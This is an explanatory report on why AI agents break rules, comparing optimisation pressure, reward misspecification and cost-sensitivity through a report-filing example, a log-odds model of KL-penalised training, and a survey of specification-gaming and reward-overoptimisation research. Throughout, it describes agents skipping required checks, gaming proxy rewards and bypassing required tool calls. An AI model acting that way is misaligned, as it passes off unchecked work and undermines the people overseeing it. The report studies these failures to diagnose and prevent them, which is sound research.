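# Optimisation pressure, reward misspecification and cost-sensitivity as causes of rule-breaking by AI agents

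## Three explanations for why an agent breaks a rule

An AI agent is a computer program that takes a series of actions towards a goal, such as looking up records, running code, filling in forms and sending messages. The people who deploy an agent usually give it rules along with the goal, and agents sometimes reach the goal by breaking the rules. Researchers commonly explain this in one of three ways. Training may have pushed the agent very hard towards a high score. The score may not have included the rule. Or the agent may have broken the rule because it was burdensome to follow. Telling these explanations apart matters in practice because each suggests a different remedy.

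Suppose a company has an agent that writes and files inspection reports. The agent must check each report's figures against the source records before filing it. Writing a report takes two minutes and the check takes ten, so the agent can file five reports an hour with the check and thirty without it. The company scores the agent only on the number of reports it files. An auditor later finds that most of the reports were filed unchecked.

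One explanation is that the agent was trained too hard. At first it ran the check nearly every time, as the human clerks it imitated had done. Over many thousands of rounds, training strengthened whatever behaviour had just raised the count. Eventually the agent skipped a check, the count went up, and training made skipping more common. If so, the remedy is to train less hard, by stopping earlier or by keeping the agent close to its original behaviour.

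Another explanation is that the company misspecified the score. It wanted checked reports but gave a point for every filed report, checked or not, so the agent earned nothing extra for checking. If so, the company should fix the score, for instance by counting a report only when the filing system holds a record of the check.

The remaining explanation is cost-sensitivity, meaning that the agent skips the check because it takes ten minutes. The agent runs the check when the records load quickly and skips it when they load slowly. If the check took two seconds, the agent would run it every time. The company should make the check faster and doesn't need to change the training or the score.

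The auditor's finding fits all of these explanations equally well. If the company guesses wrong, it might pay for faster servers and still find unchecked reports, because even a two-second check lowers the count slightly, and hard training can teach an agent to skip the check for that small gain.

### Terms

The *specification* is what the company scores, and *reward misspecification* is a gap between that and what the company wants. *Optimisation pressure* is how strongly training, selection or search pushes behaviour towards a higher score. The task has an *honest route*, which keeps the rule, and a *violating route*, which breaks it. The *violation rate* is the share of runs in which the agent breaks the rule. *Compliance cost* is what the agent gives up by following the rule. Here it is ten minutes per report, but in other tasks it may be steps, money or some chance of success. *Cost-sensitivity*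 is how much the violation rate changes when the compliance cost changes. It is a property of the agent, whereas compliance cost is a property of the task, so an agent may face a high compliance cost without its violation rate depending on that cost.

Much of the relevant theory comes from reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. A program acts and receives a number, called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to make actions with high rewards more likely. Designers can rarely express everything they want as a number, so they use a *proxy reward*, a measurable stand-in for the true objective. For example, they might use the number of reports filed as a proxy for useful inspection work.

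Most current agents are built on language models, which are programs that learn from a great deal of text to produce more text. A language model becomes an agent when developers connect it to tools, so that what it writes can trigger actions. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists booking travel, managing files and executing code among the tasks that people now give such agents. Once training is over, an agent usually receives no reward. Its habits come from training and its goal comes from written instructions, which may mention a score. So "the score left the rule out" can refer to the reward in training or the target in the instructions, which may differ.

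### Where the explanations come from

The best-known statement of the misspecification explanation is *Specification gaming*, a 2020 post by Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind. They used the term for behaviour that meets the letter of an objective but misses the outcome its designer intended, and had collected around 60 examples. In one, designers rewarded a boat-racing agent for hitting green blocks along the track, and the agent learned to circle and hit the same blocks repeatedly instead of finishing the race. They blamed the task specification, not the learning algorithm.

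Many researchers also call specification gaming "reward hacking", though some keep that name for what happens during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as specification gaming if the developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. Rule-breaking and specification gaming therefore overlap, but either can happen without the other. The boat gamed its specification without breaking any rule it had been given. An agent that skips a required check and loses points for it has broken a rule, but this is not specification gaming because the action did not score highly.

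Leaving something out of the score does not always do harm. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a cleaning robot and three rooms that matter equally to the owner. If the owner rewards the robot for cleaning two of the rooms, no change that raises its reward can leave the house worse off overall. If the reward covers only the attic, the robot scores higher by cleaning just that room than by cleaning the other two, which is worse for the owner. The paper calls a proxy hackable when some change in behaviour raises the proxy and lowers the true objective. The filing score is hackable if the company would rather have five checked reports than thirty unchecked ones.

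The optimisation explanation comes from Goodhart's law. The British economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people use it for control. *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies this to AI, arguing that optimisation enlarges small differences between what designers ask for and what they want. Part of the problem is that the measure correlates imperfectly with the goal, as when a basketball team drafts players on height alone. The filing case is closer to what *Embedded Agency* calls extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation pushes behaviour outside the range where the correlation held. A high count was a fair sign of good work among clerks who all ran the check, but it no longer is at thirty reports an hour.

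In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) trained simulated agents on imperfect proxy rewards at many levels of optimisation pressure. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward at full pressure was below a peak reached at lower pressure. They call this common though not universal, which seems right for their simulations. But the simulated worlds were small grids, trees and random networks of states, with randomly drawn rewards, so the figure is not an estimate for language-model agents. In most of the experiments, further training did not reduce the true reward, which shows that training less is not a general cure for a bad proxy.

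The cost explanation comes from economics. Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, counts Gary Becker's 1968 article among the first papers to apply economics to crime and law enforcement. In the reprint, Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the person could get by spending the same time and resources on something else. The expected utility is

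EU = p · U(Y − f) + (1 − p) · U(Y)

where Y is the gain from the offence, p the probability of conviction, f the punishment in money terms, and U the value the person puts on an income. Offences fall when p or f rises. They also fall when legal work pays better, and this is the part of the model that corresponds to making the honest route cheaper.

A *sanction* is a penalty for violation, and the *expected sanction* is its size times the chance of incurring it. In the filing case, suppose the auditor inspects one report in ten and deducts points for every missing check. An agent that skips every check files thirty reports an hour, and the auditor catches three of them. A sanction of eight points leaves the agent with six points an hour, which is still more than the five it would earn by doing the checks. A sanction of nine leaves it with three. If the check took only one minute, an agent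 that did every check would file twenty reports an hour, and a sanction of four would be enough to make skipping the worse choice.

This arithmetic assumes a risk-neutral agent, for which only the product of p and f matters. Becker shows that risk-seeking people respond more to a rise in the chance of conviction than to an equal percentage rise in the punishment, while risk-averse people respond more to the rise in punishment. It takes experiments to find out whether people or language models respond to fines as the model predicts.

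In Becker's model, some people offend because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because they have a special criminal motive. He denies that the theory assumes perfect knowledge or lightning-fast calculation. Likewise, the cost explanation for agents requires only that the violation rate changes with the cost, whether or not anything inside the agent resembles a calculation.

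### How the three causes combine

All three explanations can be true of the same act. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm whose designers wanted it to put a red Lego block on top of a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead. The reward allowed this because flipping the block also raises its bottom face. Flipping was also easier than picking the block up and placing it, which was "relatively difficult". The arm found the flip during training, which then reinforced it.

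*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar combination into a general hypothesis. A reward compresses many human concerns into one number, so quite different behaviours, such as producing a valid proof and fabricating one, can receive the same score. Optimisation then pushes the model into these blind spots because high scores are "computationally cheaper" there. The paper adds that the model and its evaluator adapt to each other over time, which can make a blind spot permanent. Cost-sensitivity is thus part of the paper's account of optimisation, where it explains the direction of the search. The hypothesis organises earlier findings and does not measure how much each cause contributes.

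In the filing case, the ten minutes affect the score only because the company counts reports per hour. Time and computation may also influence an agent's behaviour when no score measures them. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes models that do simple arithmetic in their own text when their instructions require a calculator tool. The paper suggests that the models may treat the call as unnecessary and skip it to save time or tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. This motive is a conjecture based on the models' behaviour. Skipping the call can even look like good judgement if the answer is correct.

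Optimisation can supply the skill that a violation needs, as well as strengthen a habit. Krakovna and colleagues note that a very good algorithm may find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found something similar in language models. Before reinforcement learning, some models made so little progress in the harder test environments that they never reached the point where gaming was possible. A weak model's low violation rate may therefore reflect a lack of skill rather than a tendency to follow the rule.

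Because the causes interact, it makes little sense to assign each a fixed share of the violations. With a perfect score, extra training need not lead the agent to skip any checks, but with a bad score and a slow check, the same training might lead it to skip thousands. An experimenter can study one suspected cause with a *dose-response design*, which sets the cause at several levels (a check that takes one, five or ten minutes) and records the outcome at each. Studying how causes interact takes a *crossed design*, which tests every combination of the levels of two or more causes. Either design can be undermined by a *confound*, something that changes along with the manipulated cause and could explain the result instead. For example, if the company repairs its score by having the filing system run the check automatically, it also removes the ten minutes of work, so a fall in violations would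 not show which change mattered.

### Violations and their look-alikes

These explanations concern deliberate violations, in which the agent understands the rule and could follow it but breaks it anyway. Calling a violation deliberate doesn't imply that the agent is conscious. Two other kinds of failure look the same in a log. An agent may misunderstand the rule, for instance by taking "check each report" to mean each batch of reports. Or it may understand the rule but fail to carry it out, for instance by sending the wrong file to the check or losing track of the instruction forty steps later.

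Ignorance of the rule is a poor general explanation. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), a study of agents that choose vendors, reports that the agent's stated reasoning mentioned the regulation in 96.0% of 6,743 classified violations, though mentioning a rule is not quite the same as understanding it. Other failures need no motive. Liu and colleagues describe one that benefits nobody, in which agents must cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one. The agents cancel first and discover too late that no suitable seat exists.

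Some cases are hard to assign to any one of the three explanations. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports on a poker-playing agent that wrote out its own decision rule, estimated the quantities the rule required, and then acted against the result because the hand seemed "marginal". The agent had the rule right, and there was no obvious reward for breaking it. When the researchers added an instruction to apply the rule mechanically, such misapplications fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. A second model showed a different mix of errors.

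A larger benchmark shows how hard it is to separate these explanations in realistic work. In *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026), 14 models acted for simulated patients who needed care, under rules about consent, evidence and prohibited actions. Of 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one procedural rule, and in 164 of these the agent lacked a permission it needed. When the researchers gave two of the models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that reached the outcomes and kept all the rules rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one model and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. Vasudevan and colleagues conclude that the main problem for these models is finding a valid route. This counts against the view that agents know the proper procedure and routinely prefer to ignore it. But a supplied route also spares the agent the work of searching,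 so it reduces the effort of complying as well as the agent's ignorance. The measure also combines rule-keeping with success at the task.

The causes of rule-breaking are harder to tell apart when a model has many rules to follow. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models between 10 and 160 rules at once, most of them requiring or forbidding particular words. By 80 rules, almost no response satisfied them all. A model gains nothing obvious from using a forbidden word, so these look like failures of execution. They also don't show that models break each rule often. A model that kept each rule 95% of the time, independently, would satisfy all 80 in fewer than 2% of responses. *Degradation of Language Models under Controlled Load* (2026) instead measures performance on individual rules, using the number of rules at which the chance of executing one correctly drops to one half. Across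 seven models, that number ranged from 10 to about 36. A rule's position in the list can still confound this measure. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) points out that studies that lengthen the list usually also test rules further down it.

A more complex rule normally takes more time and effort to follow because it has more steps. Suppose the company replaces its single check with a twelve-part procedure, and the auditor then finds more reports without a valid check. The agent may be avoiding the extra work, or it may be attempting the procedure and getting one of the parts wrong. Keeping the original single-command check but making it slower to run would increase the time needed to comply while leaving the difficulty nearly unchanged.

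## What the mathematics predicts for each explanation

A slower check makes complying take longer. How much this raises the violation rate depends on the agent's score and on how hard training pushed the agent towards it. To illustrate this dependence exactly, this report uses its own small mathematical model, which applies a standard formula from the theory of language-model training to the filing case.

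### A model with two routes

Suppose the company's agent repeatedly chooses whether to check its reports or skip the check. Writing a report still takes two minutes, but the check now takes four. In the six minutes an honest agent takes to write and check one report, an agent that skips the check can write three. The company gives one point per report, so skipping earns two extra points. This difference is the compliance cost measured in points, or c. If the check took two minutes, c would be 1, and if it took six, c would be 3.

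The expected sanction, s, is also in points. If the auditor examines one such stretch of work in ten and deducts twenty points when checks are missing, s is 2. The remaining quantity, g, is any other score that the agent gains by violating. Here it is zero. It would be positive if some reports failed the check and could earn their point only by going unchecked. It would be negative if the company gave a point for each recorded check, since an agent that skipped would lose that point. The violating route's total advantage is

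D = g + c − s

and a negative D means that the honest route scores higher.

Training pushes the agent towards the higher-scoring route. Developers often limit how far it can go by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Let p₀ be the violation rate before training and p the rate afterwards. Training then looks for the p that maximises

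p · D − (1/β) · KL

where KL = p · ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀))

The first term is the score that the agent expects to gain by violating at rate p. The second is the penalty, and β is the optimisation strength. A large β makes the penalty count for little. At the best p the derivative is zero:

D − (1/β) · [ln(p/(1 − p)) − ln(p₀/(1 − p₀))] = 0

The expression ln(p/(1 − p)) is the *log-odds* of violating. A rate of 50% has log-odds of 0, a rate of 73% has log-odds of 1, and a rate of 88% has log-odds of 2. Rates of 27% and 12% have log-odds of −1 and −2. If b stands for the starting model's log-odds, rearranging gives

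log-odds(violate) = b + βD = b + β(g + c − s)

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) derives the general version for language models that learn from human judgements of their answers. Training multiplies the starting probability of each possible answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. With two answers, this reduces to the log-odds formula. Gans, an economist, compares the penalty to an adjustment cost and writes its weight as λ, which is 1/β here.

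### How each cause changes the violation rate

Suppose the starting model skips the check half the time, so that b is 0, and let g − s be −2, as in the audit above. The formula then gives these violation rates:

| Setting | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| β = 1 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| β = 2 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| β = 1, expected sanction higher by 1 | 12% | 27% | 50% |

Doubling β makes the violation rate rise more steeply with cost. It raises violations at c = 3, where skipping the check scores higher, and lowers them at c = 1, where checking scores higher. At c = 2 the two routes score the same, so extra optimisation has no effect. Hard training can therefore explain a violation only if the violation scores higher than the honest route. If violations rose with training on tasks where the honest route scored higher, the cause would have to be something other than β.

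A change in the specification shifts the curve sideways. Raising the auditor's deduction from twenty points to thirty raises s by 1, so at any given cost the agent violates as often as it previously did at a cost one point lower. The sanction lowers the log-odds of a violation by β times its size, so the same change has a larger effect on a harder-trained agent. At c = 3, it cuts violations from 73% to 50% when β is 1, and from 88% to 50% when β is 2. With β close to zero, it would have almost no effect. A company that tests a new score on a lightly trained agent may therefore wrongly conclude that the score makes no difference.

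Under the cost-sensitivity explanation, an agent is more likely to skip a check when the check takes longer. A penalty large enough to make it run a quick check may be too small to make it run a slow one. The company could therefore test its score on fast servers, find few violations, and then see many more when the servers slow down, even though neither the score nor the training has changed.

The formula also shows why percentage points are a poor measure of cost-sensitivity. For a small rise in cost, the violation rate rises by β · p · (1 − p) per point, which is largest at 50% and shrinks towards zero at either end. Suppose violating is already three points ahead on a task. An agent with β = 2 violates 99.8% of the time, and another point of cost raises that by only about 0.2 percentage points. For an agent with β = 0.5, the same extra point raises the rate from 82% to 88%. The second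 agent looks far more sensitive to cost, though its log-odds move only a quarter as much.

### Why one violation rate cannot identify its cause

If an auditor observes a violation rate of 88%, the log-odds are 2. That could come from β = 2 and D = 1, from β = 1 and D = 2, or from a model that was never trained on this score but started with b = 2. The auditor can't distinguish strong pressure towards a violation that gains few points from weaker pressure towards one that gains more. Doubling all the points in the score while halving β would leave every violation rate unchanged, so the auditor can't estimate β and the size of the loophole separately from the rates alone.

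Measuring the violation rate at several costs helps to determine β, but it can't distinguish an initial reluctance to break the rule from an expected sanction. The log-odds in the top row of the table are −1, 0 and 1. They rise by 1 for each point of cost, so β must be 1. Extending the line back to zero cost gives −2, which is b + β(g − s). This could describe an agent with no initial leaning that faces an expected sanction of two points, or an agent that faces no sanction but started out reluctant to break the rule, with b = −2. The two agents would behave identically at every cost, but harder training would distinguish them. With β = 2, the agent that faces a sanction would violate in 12%, 50% and 88% of runs at the three costs, and the initially reluctant agent in 50%, 88% and 98%. Sampling the model before training would also distinguish them, since it gives b directly.

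This calculation assumes that the experimenter knows the cost in points, but experimenters usually set it in minutes or steps. Suppose an agent's log-odds rise by 0.5 for every extra minute of checking. In the filing case a minute is worth half a point, so β = 1 produces this slope. A second agent could have the same slope even if its score ignored time. It might have learned to write from the records of human clerks who skipped slow checks, in which case b would rise with the length of the check. If the company retrained both agents from their starting models with a score that ignored time, the first agent's slope would fall to zero but the second agent's would remain.

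In the basic formula, cost-sensitivity is the product of optimisation pressure and the number of points the score assigns to a minute, so it isn't a separate cause. It becomes one only if the agent responds to costs that its score leaves out.

Even someone who knows the whole formula can't always divide a change between its causes, because the split can depend on the order in which we count them. Suppose the company switches to a harder-trained agent and a slower check at the same time, going from β = 1 and c = 1 to β = 2 and c = 3. Violations rise from 27% to 88%, or 61 points. If the check had slowed down first, violations would have risen from 27% to 73%, and the harder training would then have added 15 points. If the harder training had come first, it would have cut violations by 15 points, to 12%, and the slower check would then have added 76.

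So optimisation added 15 points when it came last and removed 15 when it came first. Averaging the two orders gives it a contribution of zero, even though it mattered both times. Log-odds have the same problem, with a change of +1 in one order and −1 in the other. This happens because β multiplies c, so the effect of each depends on the level of the other.

### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In the two-route model, a score with a negative D is safe because more training always reduces violations. Real agents make many different decisions, and the weights in a score rarely match its designer's priorities across all of them. Skalse and colleagues proved that nearly every proxy is hackable in this general case.

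Their main theorem covers policies, or rules for choosing actions, that can choose at random with any probabilities. Language models do choose at random when they sample text. If the true reward is not constant, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank every policy exactly as the true reward does and those that give every policy the same reward. This is because a policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action. If the proxy and the true reward use different weights, the agent can do slightly more of one thing and slightly less of another in a way that raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

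Rewarding the cleaning robot for two of three equally valuable rooms was safe as long as it either cleaned a room or didn't, but it is no longer safe if the robot can clean a room with some probability. Suppose it always cleans the unrewarded kitchen and cleans the rewarded attic 40% of the time. Its expected reward is 0.4, and the expected value of its work to the owner is 1.4. If it stops cleaning the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, its expected reward rises to 0.5, but the expected value of its work falls to 0.5.

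Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem remains even if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. The result changes only if the set of policies is small enough. They show that for any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Policies without randomness form a finite set in their setting, which is why the robot's two-room reward could work.

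The theorems assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a reward that depends only on the current situation and action. More importantly, they ignore how training moves through the possible policies. A proxy is hackable if it ranks just one pair of policies wrongly, even if no training run would ever move from one to the other. For example, suppose the score deducts one net point for any skipped check, but skipping a boiler check does ten times as much harm as skipping a paintwork check. An agent that stops skipping two paintwork checks and starts skipping one boiler check raises its score but does more harm, so the score is hackable. But the highest-scoring behaviour is to skip nothing, and D in the log-odds formula is negative for both kinds of check, so more optimisation makes both violations rarer.

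Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. That reading seems right. The result rules out nearly all unconditional promises that a proxy is safe, but it doesn't predict that a particular agent will break a particular rule.

### Why the true reward can rise and then fall

Designers often see a proxy work well at first and cause harm later. Karwowski and colleagues explain this with geometry, which a version of the filing case illustrates. Suppose an agent starts by dividing its time equally between writing, checking and idling. The score gives 2 points for an hour of writing and 1 for an hour of checking, while the company values writing at 1 and checking at 2. Idling is worth nothing on either measure, so the agent's average hour starts out worth 1 on both.

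If training follows the steepest path up the score, it first turns idle time into writing. When the idle time runs out, the agent spends two-thirds of its time writing and one-third checking, and the score has risen to 1.67 and the true value to 1.33. After that, the agent can write more only by checking less. It ends up writing all the time, with a score of 2 and a true value of 1, no better than at the start. The KL penalty produces a smoother version of the same curve, and the true value peaks at about 1.15 when β is near 1.

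In general, the frequencies with which an agent can take each action in each situation form a shape with flat faces. In the example, it is a triangle with writing, checking and idling at its corners. Each reward corresponds to a direction. If the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's direction is less than 90 degrees, moving in the proxy's direction from inside the shape raises both rewards. When the path reaches a face, it has to bend, and the true reward may then fall or keep rising. Karwowski and colleagues prove that each unit of distance along the steepest path adds less proxy reward than the one before. They argue that this makes a fall in true reward more likely as optimisation continues.

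The same geometry gives a rule for when to stop training. If the designer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ, training should stop when the proxy reward gained per unit of distance drops below sin(θ) times the length of the proxy's reward vector, excluding any part of the reward that no policy can affect. In the writing example, the angle is 60 degrees and the threshold is 1.22. The first stretch of training gains 1.41 per unit of distance and the second gains 0.71, so the rule stops training after the first stretch, when the agent runs out of idle time.

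The guarantee holds for finite environments and depends on a correct bound for the angle. If the designer underestimates the angle, the agent may do as badly as it would with no rule. The rule is cautious because it stops as soon as any true reward within the allowed angle would begin to fall. In simulations by Karwowski and colleagues, it prevented every such fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule suits a company that would accept fewer reports to be sure of avoiding a decline.

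#### Rare answers that score well

A time limit isn't the only thing that can produce a rise and a fall. Gans first considers a reward that equals the true chance that an answer is acceptable, and proves that KL-penalised training then never lowers average quality, however strong it is. He then lets the reward mix quality with a spurious feature:

reward = α · quality + (1 − α) · spurious feature

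The spurious feature could be a confident tone that raters like. Training favours an answer for its quality and separately for the feature, and the feature's effect can dominate as β grows. Gans calls this Goodhart amplification.

His example has three possible answers. The starting model gives the first two 49% of the time each and the third 2% of the time. Their chances of being acceptable are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The third answer has much more of the spurious feature, so with α = 0.6 the rewards are 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst answer has a slightly higher reward than the best. Average quality is 0.743 before training and approaches 0.4 as optimisation strength grows without limit.

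At intermediate values of β, the formula shows average quality rising to 0.86 at β = 30, as the first answer displaces the second, then falling to 0.78 at β = 100 and 0.55 at β = 200. A designer who tested values only up to β = 30 would therefore see only improvement. The two-route model applies to the third answer and the first, with b = −3.2 and D = 0.02. Because the third answer's advantage is so small, it doesn't become as common as the first until β is about 160.

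The proposition assumes that training reaches the exact optimum and that reward is a weighted sum of quality and one spurious feature. It doesn't show that quality must fall. If the spurious feature happened to increase with quality among the answers the model can give, optimising for it wouldn't lower quality.

#### Selection without training

Optimisation pressure can also come from selection, without any further training. In *best-of-n* sampling, a system produces n candidate outputs and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Suppose an agent breaks the rule in 2% of its runs, and those runs always score higher than honest ones. If the company runs the agent ten times on each job and keeps the best-scoring result, 18% of the results it keeps will involve a violation. With fifty runs per job, 64% will. The size of the score advantage doesn't affect these percentages. If every run on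 the same route earns the same score, the violation rate jumps when D passes zero, and changes in cost have no effect on it anywhere else. The gradual slopes in the table therefore result from KL-penalised training, and other kinds of optimisation don't necessarily produce them.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, studied how the true reward changes as such selection gets stronger. Their theorem states that the average true reward either moves in one direction throughout or reverses exactly once, so it can rise steadily, rise then fall, fall then rise, or fall steadily. They call reward hacking inevitable under these methods, which is too strong, because their theorem allows the true reward to rise steadily.

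The theorem applies to methods with a single setting, such as n in best-of-n, where raising the setting consistently shifts probability towards outputs with higher proxy scores. The relative growth in an output's probability as the setting rises must also increase smoothly with its proxy score. Best-of-n meets both conditions. The true reward only has to be bounded and never negative.

That last condition is too weak. Suppose the true reward is 1 for the lowest-scoring half of outputs, 0 for the next 30%, 1 for the next 15% and 0 for the top 5%. The average true reward is 0.65 with one sample, 0.47 with four, 0.50 with eight and 0.35 with twenty, so it turns twice. A narrower claim holds for best-of-n. The method weights an output at score rank u in proportion to uⁿ⁻¹, and averaging with such weights never adds turns, so if quality rises with the proxy score up to some point and then falls,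 the average can turn at most once. This would fit a proxy with a single loophole at the top of its range, but might not fit one with several separate loopholes. A company that saw its true reward recover after a dip therefore could not assume that the recovery would last.

The shape of the curve also depends on which outputs the proxy overrates. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) calculates an example with five possible outputs and an average true reward of 0.3085 at the start. One proxy overrates two bad outputs that the starting model rarely produces. Under KL-penalised optimisation, the true reward climbs to about 0.666 and then drops to 0.398 at the strongest setting tried. Another proxy overrates a worthless output that the starting model already produces half the time, and the true reward falls from the beginning. These are exact calculations on invented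 numbers, with no language model involved, but they show that a designer can't rely on an early period of improvement as a warning of decline.

By an inequality that Wahi uses, an agent's violation rate can't differ from its starting model's by more than the square root of KL/2, where KL is the KL divergence between the two. With b = 0, β = 1 and D = 1, the KL divergence is 0.11, which allows a change of at most 24 percentage points, and the actual change is 23. But a larger divergence doesn't imply more exploitation, so comparing two agents' divergences doesn't show which is more likely to break a rule. In another of Wahi's examples, a policy with a divergence of 0.280 has moved away from the overrated output, while a policy with a divergence of only 0.013 has moved towards it.

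### Where the two-route model fails

The log-odds formula describes the best possible outcome of training, which a real training run may never reach. Suppose the starting model takes the violating route once in a million runs, and doing so gains 20 points. With β = 1, b is about −13.8 and the log-odds after training should be about 6.2, a violation rate of 99.8%. But if the agent's behaviour doesn't otherwise change, a training run of 100,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of including any violations. Without one, training has nothing to reinforce and the rate stays near zero.

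Wahi makes the same point by separating the behaviours a method could produce from those its search finds. Two training runs with identical scores, costs and optimisation strength could therefore produce one agent that almost always breaks the rule and another that almost never does. A low violation rate after hard training is also only weak evidence of a good score. The violation rate may stay flat over many levels of training and then jump when the agent first finds the exploit, instead of rising along the smooth curve that the formula gives. Measured over-optimisation curves can help show which of these patterns occurs in practice.

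The formula also treats b as fixed while β varies, but developers train models in stages, and each stage may start from the previous stage's model. Suppose an agent begins with b = 0 and trains at β = 1 on a score that gives violating a two-point advantage. Its violation rate reaches 88%. The company then corrects the score so that violating loses a point, and trains for another stage at β = 1. The log-odds of violating fall from 2 to 1, and the agent still violates 73% of the time. If the second stage had instead penalised distance from the original model, the optimal violation rate would have been 27%.

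An auditor who arrives after the second stage finds a sound score and a high violation rate. The violations come from a score that the company no longer uses, and more training on the new one would reduce them. The auditor could easily conclude, wrongly, that the agent skips the check because it is slow, or that training was too intense.

Training on other tasks can also shift b. An agent that has earned rewards for shortcuts in programming might be readier to take them when filing reports, even if it has never trained on a filing score. This makes comparisons between lightly and heavily trained agents hard to interpret, because b and β may both differ. One way to check for a difference in b is to compare the agents where D is zero, because the violation rate there depends only on b. In the table, both agents violate in 50% of runs at c = 2. If the more heavily trained agent had violated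 in 60% of them, a difference in β could not explain the gap. This check requires knowing the cost at which both routes score equally, which an outside experimenter usually doesn't know for a finished agent whose training rewards are private.

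## Training experiments that vary the reward or the amount of optimisation

Researchers who train their own agents can choose the reward and the amount of training, which an outsider testing a finished agent can't do. In most experiments so far, they have kept a flawed reward fixed and varied something else, usually the optimisation. Few experiments gave the agent an explicit rule, so researchers have mostly measured the true reward or how often the agent games its score, and only occasionally how often it breaks a rule.

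### Two early experiments

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed rewards across four simulated environments: road traffic, an epidemic, a video game and insulin treatment for a diabetic patient. Some rewards gave the designer's aims the wrong weights, and others measured an aim in the wrong way or in only part of the environment. For each reward, they trained agents with neural networks of different sizes. The largest network had between a hundred and ten thousand times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest.

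The true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those it fell suddenly as the networks grew. One agent controlled a car joining a highway. The designers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Small networks merged the car, which slowed the other traffic a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, so the many cars on the highway kept their speed but the stopped car made no progress. A designer extrapolating from the small networks would not have expected this.

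The reward stayed the same within each comparison, so the flaw alone can't explain the change. But the true reward did not drop in the other four cases, so extra capacity lowered it only in combination with certain flaws. In one of those four, the reward encouraged the game-playing agent to survive while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and also earned more points in the game, which was the true reward.

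Pan and colleagues also varied the number of training steps in the game, using a reward that gave too little weight to smooth flying. Longer training first raised the true reward and then lowered it. But their overview, based mainly on varying network size, lists what appears to be the same reward as harmless. If it is the same, whether they found that optimisation did harm depended on how they measured it.

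Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied language models that answer written requests. Developers often train such models against a reward model, a program that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two answers they would prefer. Because human comparisons are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model instead of people and treated its score as the true or "gold" reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels to serve as proxies. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked how the gold reward changed.

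They measured optimisation by KL divergence from the starting model. With d as the square root of that divergence, and A and B as constants fitted to the data, the gold reward R followed these curves:

best-of-n: R = d(A − B · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(A − B · log d)

The best-of-n curve peaks at d = A/(2B) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using n up to 1,000, and it then accurately predicted the results for n up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it also fitted training methods with no separate reward model, but a simple quadratic in d fitted about as well.

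The experiment also varied the quality of the specification. With the language model's size fixed, larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons was barely better than chance. Gao and colleagues found that results varied regularly with proxy size but less regularly with the amount of data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they did not give an explicit law for data.

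This comes closer to a crossed design than Pan and colleagues' work because it varies both the proxy and the amount of optimisation. But the proxies had many small errors of judgement, and none left out a particular rule. There was also no separate honest route whose cost the researchers could change.

### What each measure of optimisation also changes

Network size, training steps, KL divergence and the n in best-of-n sampling all serve as measures of optimisation pressure. But raising any of them can also change what the agent can do, or how likely it is to find the exploit.

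| Measure | Capability | Discovery of the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Network size | Usually rises | A larger network may carry out exploits that a smaller one cannot |
| Training steps | Usually rises with practice | More attempts give more chances to find it |
| KL divergence | May rise, fall or stay the same | A large change may miss it and a small one may find it |
| Best-of-n | The model stays the same, but the best of its outputs improves | A larger batch is more likely to contain it, if the model ever produces it |

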